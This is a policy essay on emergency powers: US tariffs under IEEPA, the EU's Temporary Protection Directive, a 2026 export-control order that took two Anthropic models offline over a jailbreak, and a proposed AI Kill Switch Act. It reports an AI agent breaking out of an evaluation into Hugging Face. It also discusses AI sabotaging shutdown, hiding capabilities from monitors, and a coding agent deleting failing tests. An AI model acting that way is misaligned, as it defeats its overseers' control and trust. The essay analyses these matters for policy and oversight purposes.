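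### The 2025 tariffs

Soon after returning to office in January 2025, Trump declared one emergency over illegal drugs from Canada, Mexico and China, and another over the trade deficit. To address the first, he imposed a 25% duty on most Canadian and Mexican goods and 10% on most Chinese goods. To address the second, he imposed a duty of at least 10% on imports from every trading partner, with higher rates for dozens of countries.

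He could then change the rates as often as he liked. In April he raised the trade-deficit tariff on Chinese goods from 34% to 84%, and the next day to 125%, bringing the total on most of them to 145%. Later he exempted beef, coffee and some fertilisers. He also used IEEPA to impose tariffs on Brazil and India (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The law firm Reed Smith calls the tariffs on Brazil "free speech" tariffs in *SCOTUS strikes down IEEPA tariffs, leaves refund question open*.

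No president had used IEEPA for tariffs before. This was mission creep on a very large scale, and the Act's long record of use made it easier. The procedure for declaring an emergency was familiar, the courts had rarely interfered, and Congress could stop the president only with a majority it was almost certain not to get.

### What the Supreme Court decided

Two small businesses sued in Washington, and five others and 12 states sued in the Court of International Trade, which hears customs cases. Both courts ruled against the government in May 2025. The government appealed and kept collecting the tariffs in the meantime. On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court held six to three that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs.

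Chief Justice John Roberts based his opinion on two words in the Act, "regulate" and "importation". IEEPA lists nine things a president may do, and imposing a tariff or duty is not one of them. When Congress has allowed tariffs in other laws, it has used the words "tariff" or "duty" and has usually capped the rate or duration. A power to regulate also does not normally include a power to tax. For example, the Securities and Exchange Commission may regulate the trading of shares, but the government conceded that the agency may not tax that trading. IEEPA's power to regulate also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids the federal government to tax, so the government's reading would have made part of the Act unconstitutional.

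The government replied that Congress had deliberately made the text broad. It argued that nobody can foresee every emergency, so a legislature that wants a president to be able to respond has to grant wide discretion, and judges who read the grant narrowly defeat its purpose. It added that the Act lets a president ban imports outright, and that a tariff is milder than a ban. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who voted against the tariffs, agreed that the language was broad and that the Act allowed restrictions harsher than tariffs.

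I find the second argument harder to answer. The majority replied that a tariff is different in kind because it raises revenue. That difference matters for how long an emergency lasts. A ban on imports costs the government money and annoys voters, so a president has reasons to lift it, whereas the revenue from a tariff is a reason to keep it. The government told the Court that the tariffs would cut the deficit by a projected $4 trillion, which doesn't sound like a temporary measure.

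On the first argument, Roberts quoted a warning from a 1952 case that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". He wrote that Congress must speak clearly when it delegates a power of great economic importance, even in an emergency law. But only Gorsuch and Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined that part. The other three justices in the majority thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough. It is therefore unsettled whether courts will read emergency statutes narrowly as a class, and anyone drafting one for AI should name each intended power.

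The justices did not decide whether the drug traffic or the trade deficit was really an emergency, and the government had argued that no court could review that declaration. They also declined to define the rest of the president's power over imports. The president can still prohibit transactions under IEEPA, although the government used export-control law instead when it took two of Anthropic's models offline four months after the ruling.

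By the time the Supreme Court ruled, the first tariffs on Chinese goods had been in force for just over a year and the worldwide tariffs for more than ten months. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs* dates the announcement of the worldwide tariffs to April 2025. The challengers had won in every court that ruled on the question, but the government kept collecting the tariffs. It had taken in over $130 billion, according to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, and the Court left the question of refunds to the trade court. A refund does little for an importer that has already gone out of business. A developer that took a year to win its case against an unlawful halt would have a similar complaint, since a year is a long time in AI.

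Within hours the administration imposed new tariffs under Section 122 of a 1974 trade law. The president had to switch from a power with no built-in ceiling to one that caps the rate at 15% and the duration at 150 days.

### A European law with no number in it

The EU wrote its law after the wars in Bosnia and Kosovo drove out hundreds of thousands of people at once and each country improvised its response. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2001/55/EC* (2001), known as the Temporary Protection Directive, allows a whole group to receive protection together, whereas an ordinary asylum system examines applicants one by one. Members of the group get a residence permit, the right to work, help with housing and medical care, and schooling for their children, and they can still apply for asylum.

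The trigger is a "mass influx", which the directive defines as the arrival of "a large number of displaced persons" from a particular country or area, without specifying a number. The European Commission, the EU's executive, must first propose activation. The Council, where ministers from the member states vote, must then agree by a qualified majority, which is at least 15 states with 65% of the EU's population, as ICMPD's *The war in Ukraine and the renaissance of temporary protection* explains. The Commission must consider a member state's request for a proposal but need not grant it.

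### Refusals in 2011 and 2015

Italy and Malta made the first serious request for activation in 2011, when people were fleeing Tunisia and Libya. About 55,000 reached the Italian island of Lampedusa by boat between January and September. The other governments refused, saying the conditions were not met. They may have been right, because the arrivals were too many for Lampedusa but few for an EU of around 500 million people.

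It is much harder to say the same about 2015. Nearly a million people crossed the Mediterranean that year, and European countries registered about 370,000 asylum applications from Syrians alone. The Commission and the governments again declined to use the directive, preferring compulsory relocation, according to Agence Europe's *Ukrainian refugees, EU could activate 2001 directive on immediate temporary protection*. They set quotas to move some 160,000 asylum seekers out of Greece and Italy, but that system broke down, as Good Authority's *The E.U. granted Ukrainian refugees temporary protection* recounts. In March 2016 the EU made a deal with Turkey to stop the crossings.

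Meltem İneli Ciğer, a Turkish law professor who had studied the directive since 2011, once gave six explanations for its disuse. Some concerned its design, such as the vague definition and the slow, complicated procedure, and others concerned what governments wanted. States that received few refugees had little reason to vote for activation, many feared that generous rights would attract more people, and some thought their asylum systems could cope.

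The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2020) reported that agreement among member states on activating the directive had been "hardly possible", and concluded that it no longer suited their situation and needed repeal. The Commission proposed replacing it with a new status called immediate protection. Some scholars also thought the directive was dead, as Trauner and Valodskaite (2022) recall.

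### Eight days in 2022

The repeal had not gone through when Russia invaded Ukraine.

| Date in 2022 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Russia invades Ukraine |
| 27 February | EU ministers express broad support for activating the directive |
| 1 March | More than 650,000 people have arrived from Ukraine |
| 2 March | The Commission proposes activation |
| 3 March | Ministers reach a political agreement |
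| 4 March | The Council adopts the decision unanimously, with effect from the same day |

The procedure, which had been considered slow, took two days from proposal to adoption, according to the dates on the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Implementing Decision* (2022) and a note by the Council of the European Union (2022). The vague definition caused no trouble either. İneli Ciğer concluded that a lack of political will lay behind all six explanations, and that the will appeared in 2022 because Ukrainians were white, Christian and European.

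The double standard is hard to deny, but I don't think it is the whole explanation, and İneli Ciğer's own account gives several others. One is speed, since in six days the EU received nearly three times as many people from Ukraine as had crossed the Mediterranean in October 2015, the busiest month of that year. Ukrainians could also enter without a visa, so governments could not easily keep them out, and there was no equivalent of Turkey to pay for holding them back. Because governments could not realistically refuse entry, temporary protection was the easiest way to avoid hundreds of thousands of individual asylum cases.

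The EU's temporary protection seems to have worked. It covered 4.38 million people from Ukraine on 31 May 2026, according to *EU countries agree to extend temporary protection for those fleeing Ukraine*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). Germany hosted almost 1.28 million of them and Poland around 970,000. Ukrainians made only 94,390 asylum applications between February 2022 and March 2026, or about one for every 46 people protected.

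### Six years of temporary protection

Ending the protection has been much harder than starting it. Under the directive, protection lasts one year, with automatic extensions of up to another year. The Council may then vote to extend it "by up to one year", and has now done so four times.

| How the term was set | Protection lasts until |
|---|---|
| Activation, March 2022 | 4 March 2023 |
| Automatic extensions | 4 March 2024 |
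| Council decision, October 2023 | 4 March 2025 |
| Council decision, June 2024 | 4 March 2026 |
| Council decision, July 2025 | 4 March 2027 |
| Council decision, July 2026 | 4 March 2028 |

I doubt the text allows this. İneli Ciğer had described the directive as protecting people for up to three years, and the European Parliament's summary of the law also gives a maximum duration that adds up to three. Under the directive, protection ends when "the maximum duration has been reached", which suggests that there is a maximum. The Commission thinks the Council can use the clause again whenever the reasons for protection persist. That reading is possible, since the clause doesn't explicitly limit the Council to using it once, but I think the three-year reading is more natural. Few people have had a reason to challenge the Commission's reading, because the refugees want to stay protected and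 the governments want to avoid the asylum claims.

The European expiry is still a stronger check than the American one. The president can extend an American emergency with a signature, and ending it over the president's objection takes two thirds of Congress. European protection ends automatically unless the Commission makes a case for extending it and a qualified majority votes in favour. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Implementing Decision extending temporary protection* (2026) justifies the latest extension with several pages on civilian casualties, power cuts and refugees' own plans. Anyone can check whether the war is still going on. The yearly vote has not yet ended the protection, but it has forced governments to justify continuing it.

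It has also let governments change the terms. Since 31 July 2026, new applicants have had to show, where relevant, that they have met their military obligations in Ukraine, according to the EU's asylum agency, the EUAA. The change does not affect people who already had protection. The Commission said openly that one aim was to protect Ukraine's ability to defend itself. That may be a good aim, but it has little to do with sparing asylum offices from a sudden rush, so adding it is a mild case of mission creep.

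The Council can end protection early if it finds that people can return safely and permanently. Otherwise protection lapses when the Council stops extending it. Either way, the Commission fears that millions of people would apply for asylum at once, which the directive was meant to prevent. In September 2025 the Council therefore agreed on a gradual exit, in which people move to ordinary permits based on work, study or family, and others get help to go home when conditions allow. In one survey that the Commission cites, only 14% of respondents were determined to return, while about a fifth were determined not to. The directive sets out activation in some detail but was written mostly on the assumption that refugees would go home. An order to slow AI could have the same gap if it specified how to stop a training run but not what would have to be true before the run could restart.

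### What two decades of disuse did

The directive fits poorly with the claim that unused controls decay, because it went unused and untested for more than 20 years and then worked within days. Fukushima's operators, by contrast, could not tell whether their condenser was running when they needed it.

The directive stayed usable mostly because it had few procedures of its own that could decay. It required a vote by EU ministers, who vote on other matters all the time, and residence permits from national immigration offices, which issue them every day. It also required national contact points to share information, but by 2022 governments had newer networks for this. The American exchanges similarly plan to reopen after a 20% fall by following their normal morning routine.

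Some parts of the directive had still gone out of date. It promised money from a European Refugee Fund that no longer existed under that name, so the Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Decision establishing the existence of a mass influx* (2022) treated this as a reference to the fund's successor. The decision also brought in agencies that were new or had gained powers since 2001, and noted that member states had agreed not to apply a rule under which each country must take back people who move on to another. Lawyers can quickly fix an outdated reference by agreeing to read it differently, but that doesn't work for a corroded valve or for firmware that has stopped accepting an old signing key.

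Reception capacity was less ready. A few countries had reported spare places for just over 310,000 people, less than half the number who had already arrived by 1 March. The Council was counting on many Ukrainians to join relatives and friends in the large diaspora across Europe. If the refugees had known fewer people in the EU, the same legal decision might have led to a much worse reception.

The directive failed when it was needed in 2011 and 2015 because governments chose not to use it, even though it was ready for use. More testing would not have helped, because no drill can show how ministers will vote when the people arriving are unpopular. A numerical trigger might have helped by making the refusal in 2015 harder to justify, although it could also have become outdated, as the triggers for US trading halts did when they were fixed in points. The directive's vague trigger avoided that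 problem but let governments decide whose emergency counted.

Disuse did nearly lead to the directive's repeal, because it persuaded the Commission that the directive was useless. Parliament and the Council have since agreed to keep it in the EU's new asylum rules, which took effect in June 2026. A standby law on AI would face the same risk every year it went unused, and its opponents could also argue that an unused power is unnecessary.

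## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

In June 2026 the US government took two Anthropic models offline in an evening using export controls, which govern what American companies may send abroad. The law was written for other purposes, and nobody had previously enforced it against access to an AI model, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). By contrast, the EU went two decades without using a law written for the kind of crisis it faced in 2022.

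### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, who use it to find and fix weaknesses in software. Fable 5 went to the general public with filters that block many hacking-related requests.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company not to give foreign nationals access to either model without a licence, "until further notice", and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the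 US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order took effect at once, and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Within hours it had switched both models off for every customer, but its other models stayed available.

Access came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could supply Mythos 5 without a licence to an attached list of US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, and could let its own foreign staff use the model. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed offline. On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Anthropic restored access on 1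 July.

The government's influence outlasted the requirement, which was in force for 18 days. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it was still coordinating with officials over which other Glasswing partners should get Mythos 5.

### What was wrong with Fable 5

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way to get past some of the model's safeguards. The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was and what happened next.

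Rozenshtein summarises the administration's version, as given by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. In Sacks's account, a "highly credible trusted partner" demonstrated the jailbreak, officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. He compared the result to a working cyber weapon and described the order as a last resort. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with the White House. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House hearing in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Asked who had done the analysis, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing unit.

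Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw, which exposed a few minor, known vulnerabilities. It later tested whether eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report, and all eight did. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, reports that Anthropic also says it received a 90-minute ultimatum with no technical details.

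Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, argued in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that the two accounts cannot both be true, but they may overlap more than that. A company that thinks a flaw is trivial might well decline to withdraw its main product within 90 minutes, and officials might fairly call that a refusal.

The public evidence on how serious the flaw was favours Anthropic. Anthropic showed the research to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who concluded that the controls harmed American cybersecurity. Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers found both its old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. All this evidence comes through Anthropic, but the government has published no technical finding to contradict it.

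Officials may have had other reasons. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. Anthropic says nobody raised this concern with the company.

Hoefer also points out that the two sides may have applied different tests. Anthropic asked whether Fable 5 let an attacker do anything that other models did not. A government could ask only whether the model had a dangerous ability. Anthropic's test keeps restrictions rare, but officials who wait for proof that an ability is new may act too late, because nobody can take an ability back once it has spread. The second test is easier to apply and would cover almost every advanced model. Lutnick's letter gave no reasons, so other developers could not tell which test they had to pass.

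### A licence requirement by letter

Commerce usually controls a product by publishing a rule that applies to everyone who sells it. An "is informed" letter is much quicker, and Commerce does not have to invite public comment first. The bureau privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction, and the requirement takes effect immediately. A competitor selling something similar can continue without one. Kessler told the House that these letters do not necessarily go through the review by other departments that licence applications receive, and that this one had not.

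According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has fairly regularly sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, and has often followed them with a public rule. Officials therefore knew the procedure well, but they had never used it on a group as broad as all foreigners everywhere.

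Lutnick cited two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other, a regulation, lets the bureau require a licence when a product might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

The second provision fits the order badly. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick did not identify any military-intelligence use of the models, and that he barred people of every nationality under a rule about a short list of countries. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) is more sympathetic. It says the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign spies, but the firm knows of no precedent for turning that worry into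 a worldwide licence requirement.

Commerce may not have followed all the procedures the first provision required. Four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June, published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether he had completed the interagency and public-notice process that the Act requires before Commerce identifies an emerging technology. Kessler later told the House that no interagency review was necessary.

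### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

When a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States, the export regulations treat this as an export to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a deemed export.

The rule could plausibly apply to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model and let anyone with enough computing power run a copy. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, because they send questions to the company's servers and get answers back. So a control on the weights alone would affect some of Anthropic's engineers and almost none of its users.

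For years Commerce had held that remote use of software was not an export. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions to that effect, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been largely unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

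Commerce could defend the order by arguing that a model's answers are controlled technology. Rozenshtein suggests they might be if they contain information needed to build a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. Harvard Law Review replies that Lutnick named the models, not their answers, and did not specify any controlled item.

The other defence relies on distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If a foreign laboratory can copy a model this way, access starts to look like a transfer. But in a similar case, the deemed-export rule excludes finished programs even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from them.

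The critics have the stronger case under the existing rules. Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible on its face, but he wrote before Bloomberg published the letter. Other laws would not clearly have worked better. The Treasury's sanctions under IEEPA already cover some cloud services, but the Act exempts "informational materials", which may include a model's answers.

### The lawsuit

On 23 June, a customer, Legion LegalTech, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion is an American company whose software drafts and manages legal cases. It was building Fable 5 into its products and employed developers in Canada. The company argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority and that no existing control covered models hosted in the cloud.

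Legion dropped the case after access returned. Its lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No judge ruled on that question, so Commerce could send the same letter again with its authority still in doubt.

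The importers who challenged the 2025 tariffs won, but too late for some. Legion had the opposite problem, because the order it challenged ended a week after it sued. A government can avoid a ruling almost indefinitely if it lifts each order before a court decides. Stock exchange trading halts are also too short to appeal, but they last only minutes and their triggers are published. Lutnick's letter had no published trigger, end date or stated conditions for lifting the order. The four House members had to ask who in the administration could restore access.

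### Quick to work and hard to aim

The order worked very quickly. It needed only one official's signature, and Anthropic could already shut the models off because it ran them on servers it could control. AI companies routinely switch models on and off, so this ability had no time to decay. Customers did not have to do anything, unlike DigiCert's customers, who had to replace their certificates. Anthropic also obeyed while publicly disagreeing, as acceptance of an emergency order requires.

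The method works only if the company hosts its own model and fears American law. Krikorian notes that in the week of the ban two Chinese developers, Moonshot and Z.ai, released models that anyone could download. A letter from Washington could not have recalled those copies. The order also covered only access to two finished models and did not forbid Anthropic to train another, so it is weak evidence about whether a government could slow AI development.

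The order was also very imprecise. It used a legal provision about a few hostile intelligence services to ban all foreigners, and because Anthropic could not separate foreign users from the rest, the ban in effect covered everyone. Anthropic described it as the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

Better identity records would have made the shutdown narrower. The regulations count citizens and lawful permanent residents as American, so an internet address or payment card cannot establish who qualifies. Blocking by location, for example, would cut off an American in Berlin but not a French student in Boston. Anthropic would have needed passports or residence papers from its users. Provenance tools would not have provided this information, because they identify chips and files, not users' citizenship.

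Those records might also make such orders easier to issue. The administration had reason to settle quickly because, as Rozenshtein observes, a long ban on a leading model could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. If Americans had kept their access, far fewer voters and companies would have complained, and the order might have lasted much longer. The records would also be a tempting target for hackers, like the data on wiretaps that Salt Typhoon copied.

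The 26 June letter suggests a simpler way to make an order precise, which is to list the approved organisations. A list is much easier to apply than a nationality test, at least for a specialised model with few users. It would not work for a consumer product like Fable 5, and it lets officials choose the model's customers.

### Losses and gains

Security defenders were the order's most vocal critics. By 16 June, nearly 150 security leaders had signed an open letter asking the administration to reverse it, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised the letter. He feared the order would set a precedent that "American models can't do defensive security research".

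Krikorian reports that the Firefox team fixed 271 bugs found by the earlier Mythos Preview, and that by late May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects. Developers had patched only 97 of those flaws, or about 6%. If repairs are that far behind, losing a bug-finding tool for two or three weeks probably did limited damage, though a longer ban could have done much more.

Ordinary users also lost less than they might have. By Gizmodo's count, Fable 5 had been public for just over three days, so few businesses could have come to depend on it. An order against a model that hospitals or banks had used for a year would be a harsher test.

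The order may have done more lasting harm abroad. Bruno Retailleau, a former French interior minister who is running for president, wrote that a nation dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight", as Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts. A week before the order, a presidential memorandum had told US agencies to make sure no company could disable, without federal approval, an AI system their personnel relied on. The government then made Anthropic cut off US allies, many of which were using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems. CEPA concluded that any ally that builds on American AI must now plan for losing it. In 2025, when such a cutoff was still hypothetical, China's regulator had expressed the same worry about Nvidia's chips.

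The clearest benefit is a new filter that Anthropic trained with the government's help during the ban. Anthropic says it blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also rejects more harmless programming requests than before. The filter somewhat supports the administration's account, because it shows a fix was possible within weeks. But if many other models could do the same thing, blocking it in one kept little from attackers.

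Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and faster warnings about jailbreaks. It began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The draft scores how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how hard it is to find. The government could sensibly use a scale like this to decide when to issue future orders, but it would have been more useful if it had existed before the June order.

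No public evidence shows that the ban prevented an attack. This is at most weak evidence against the ban, since a prevented attack may leave no trace and officials may hold classified information. But without a published reason, nobody outside the government can judge whether the benefit outweighed the harm.

### Licensing in practice

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order called this voluntary and disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing". Observers on the left and right have argued that a licensing system exists anyway.

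The main evidence comes from OpenAI, which released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. In *What Should Be Done* (2026), a writer at the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation recalled describing the executive order as an involuntary approval system when Trump signed it, and took the Anthropic and OpenAI cases as confirmation. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reached the same conclusion from the left, but allowed that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

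No rule requires approval, and OpenAI agreed to wait. But Kessler said at the July hearing, according to S&P Global, that developers who skip the voluntary route now know the bureau can restrict who gets their models. A developer planning a release has good reason to take that into account. Having used the control once, the government now has continuing influence over releases and may never need to send a second letter to keep it.

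A private request that a company accepts is harder to review than Lutnick's letter, which Legion could challenge because it had a date, a text and a named legal basis. A private request leaves very little for a court to examine, and the customers who have to wait may never learn why.

The administration says it completed its review framework on 1 August, but it did not publish the document. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the campaign group Protect Democracy sued on 1 September for the framework, its legal basis and the names of the participating companies. The framework was still secret in mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covers.

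Critics of the June order mostly accept that the government should be able to restrict a dangerous model. Anthropic agrees, provided the process is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider a temporary power with compulsory disclosure and access to the courts. Bills introduced over the summer would create such a power.

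## The AI Kill Switch Act and rival proposals

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026, three weeks after Anthropic's models came back online. The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order large AI companies to restrict or shut down their systems, and would require the companies to keep the means of doing so. The Secretary would act through the director of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.

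Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Lieu cited the break-in when he presented the bill, but the text is dated 13 July, eight days before the disclosure. According to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), he also cited the administration's recent restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, which probably had more to do with the original idea.

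### Who is covered and what they must keep ready

The bill covers any company that runs a large AI system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Developing the system must have taken more than $100 million worth of computing at American cloud prices. The bill exempts anyone who offers a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

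These tests would cover the leading companies but not a new company in its first year of sales, however dangerous its model, because the revenue test is based on past revenue. They would probably also not cover a developer that only publishes its model's weights for download, although nobody could shut down the downloaded copies.

Within 90 days of enactment, the department would have to issue a rule requiring each company to be able to:

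- stop inference, the process by which a trained model produces its answers
- cut off users' access
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use
- shut the system down

Politico also lists throttling, or slowing a system down, among the abilities companies would have to build. But the bill only requires the Secretary to consider mandating throttling and other partial measures, such as disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. The Secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. If the final rule left out the partial measures, a company could comply by preparing only an off switch.

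The list does not mention training. After an incident, the Secretary could order any "proportionate" action, which might include pausing a training run, but the company would not have been required to prepare for that. The government could then have the authority to stop a run when the company has no tested way to do so.

### What would permit an order

The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

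- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

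Only the second kind of incident requires actual harm. Read literally, the fourth could cover a coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program. Officials looking for a covered incident could therefore often find one, and the main restraint on them would be the requirement to respond proportionately.

In another respect the trigger is narrow, because it does not cover dangers that officials only foresee. The jailbreak that prompted the June order would probably not have qualified, because the model was not pursuing a goal of its own and no public evidence linked the flaw to deaths or large losses.

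### The July break-in

The bill might not have covered the July break-in either. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that covered incidents must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and that the bill is aimed at systems offered to third parties. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the break-in happened during an internal evaluation, which prompted models to attempt advanced hacking to measure their abilities. The agent combined a GPT model with one that OpenAI had not yet released.

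Neither obstacle is decisive. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and an agent that has broken into another company has left that environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could have argued that the whole episode was a test. As for the unreleased model, the bill defines a covered system only by computing cost, but a covered company must offer "such technology" to others. A court could read the two definitions together as either including or excluding the model.

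Hugging Face announced the break-in the week before OpenAI explained it. Neither Roll Call nor Politico reports who first noticed the agent, how long it ran or what stopped it. OpenAI said it was strengthening the protections around future training and evaluations, which concerns containment more than shutdown. The incident is good evidence that a test environment can fail, but it gives little evidence of whether a company can stop an agent that has escaped.

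The bill would help the government learn such details by requiring companies to report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The public might not find out, since the bill exempts companies' non-public information from freedom-of-information requests. Fifteen days is also a long time if the department needs the report before it can decide whether to issue an order.

### Challenging an order

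Once the Secretary issues an order, the company must act "as soon as practicable". It must preserve the model's weights and operating data, warn users where it can, and confirm that it has carried out the order. The department must then verify this, by inspection or otherwise.

The company has until noon on Wednesday to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but doing so does not pause the order. If it files at the last moment, the Secretary has until noon the following Monday to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company also has 60 days from the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it.

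A week is quick for an official answer, but the answer comes from the official who gave the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court and does not direct it to expedite the case. Only the company may petition under the bill, so a customer like Legion LegalTech, which sued over the June order, would need another legal route. The Secretary must report each order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and does not require anyone to publish the order.

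A company could face penalties of up to $2 million a day for breaking the general rules and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The higher penalty comes to $7.3 billion over a year. That would ruin a company that only just met the revenue test, but one earning much more than $20 million a day could afford to ignore an order for a while. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed penalties tied to a company's worldwide revenue, which would avoid this problem. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to sue, and a company would find it harder to treat a judge's injunction as a business expense.

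### No drills

The bill requires companies to "maintain" their shutdown capability but not to test it. The department's audits begin only after a company confirms that it has carried out an order. Voluntary shutdown standards might recommend drills, but the standards are due 180 days after enactment, three months after the compulsory rule they would presumably help companies follow.

Daily use would keep much of the required capability working anyway, as the June shutdown showed. The parts that nobody uses on an ordinary day are more likely to decay. Staff may never have stopped an agent that was working against them, or moved a hospital to a backup system at short notice, and the department would have no practice either.

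A clause on technical defects could make this worse. A defect that breaks the rules does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This sensibly spares companies that find and repair faults, but a company that never tests its switch may not discover a fault until an emergency. It could then argue that it had 30 days to make repairs before it owed any penalty.

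Excluding structured tests from the list of incidents is better for drills, because a company could then check whether its model resists shutdown without creating grounds for an order against itself. The drawback is that the company would not have to report a bad result.

### How the power could spread

An order would last until the Secretary withdrew it or a court set it aside, and the bill does not say what a company must do to have it lifted. Presidents have renewed some American emergency declarations for decades, but even those require a yearly notice.

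The department would also have to redefine the covered companies and systems by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, so the $500 million and $100 million figures are only starting values. Roll Call reports that CISA would decide which incidents are covered as well, but the bill's text limits the yearly update to companies and systems.

Updating the figures makes sense because a dangerous model may cost less than $100 million to develop as computing gets cheaper and training methods improve. A fixed threshold would go out of date, as did the point triggers that American stock exchanges used until 1998. Lieu has since argued that Congress should set broad principles and leave agencies to carry them out, because detailed requirements in a statute may need revisiting (Saxena, 2026, *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch*). But the Secretary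 could also extend the bill to much smaller companies without another vote in Congress. The bill requires the Secretary to weigh the burden on small businesses, but it also allows "such other factors as the Secretary determines relevant".

The power to suspend accounts is a more direct route to mission creep. Companies would have to be able to suspend any account that they or the Secretary identified as posing a risk of a covered incident, a violation of law or a breach of the service's terms. Terms of service forbid many things unrelated to catastrophe, such as sharing a password or sending spam.

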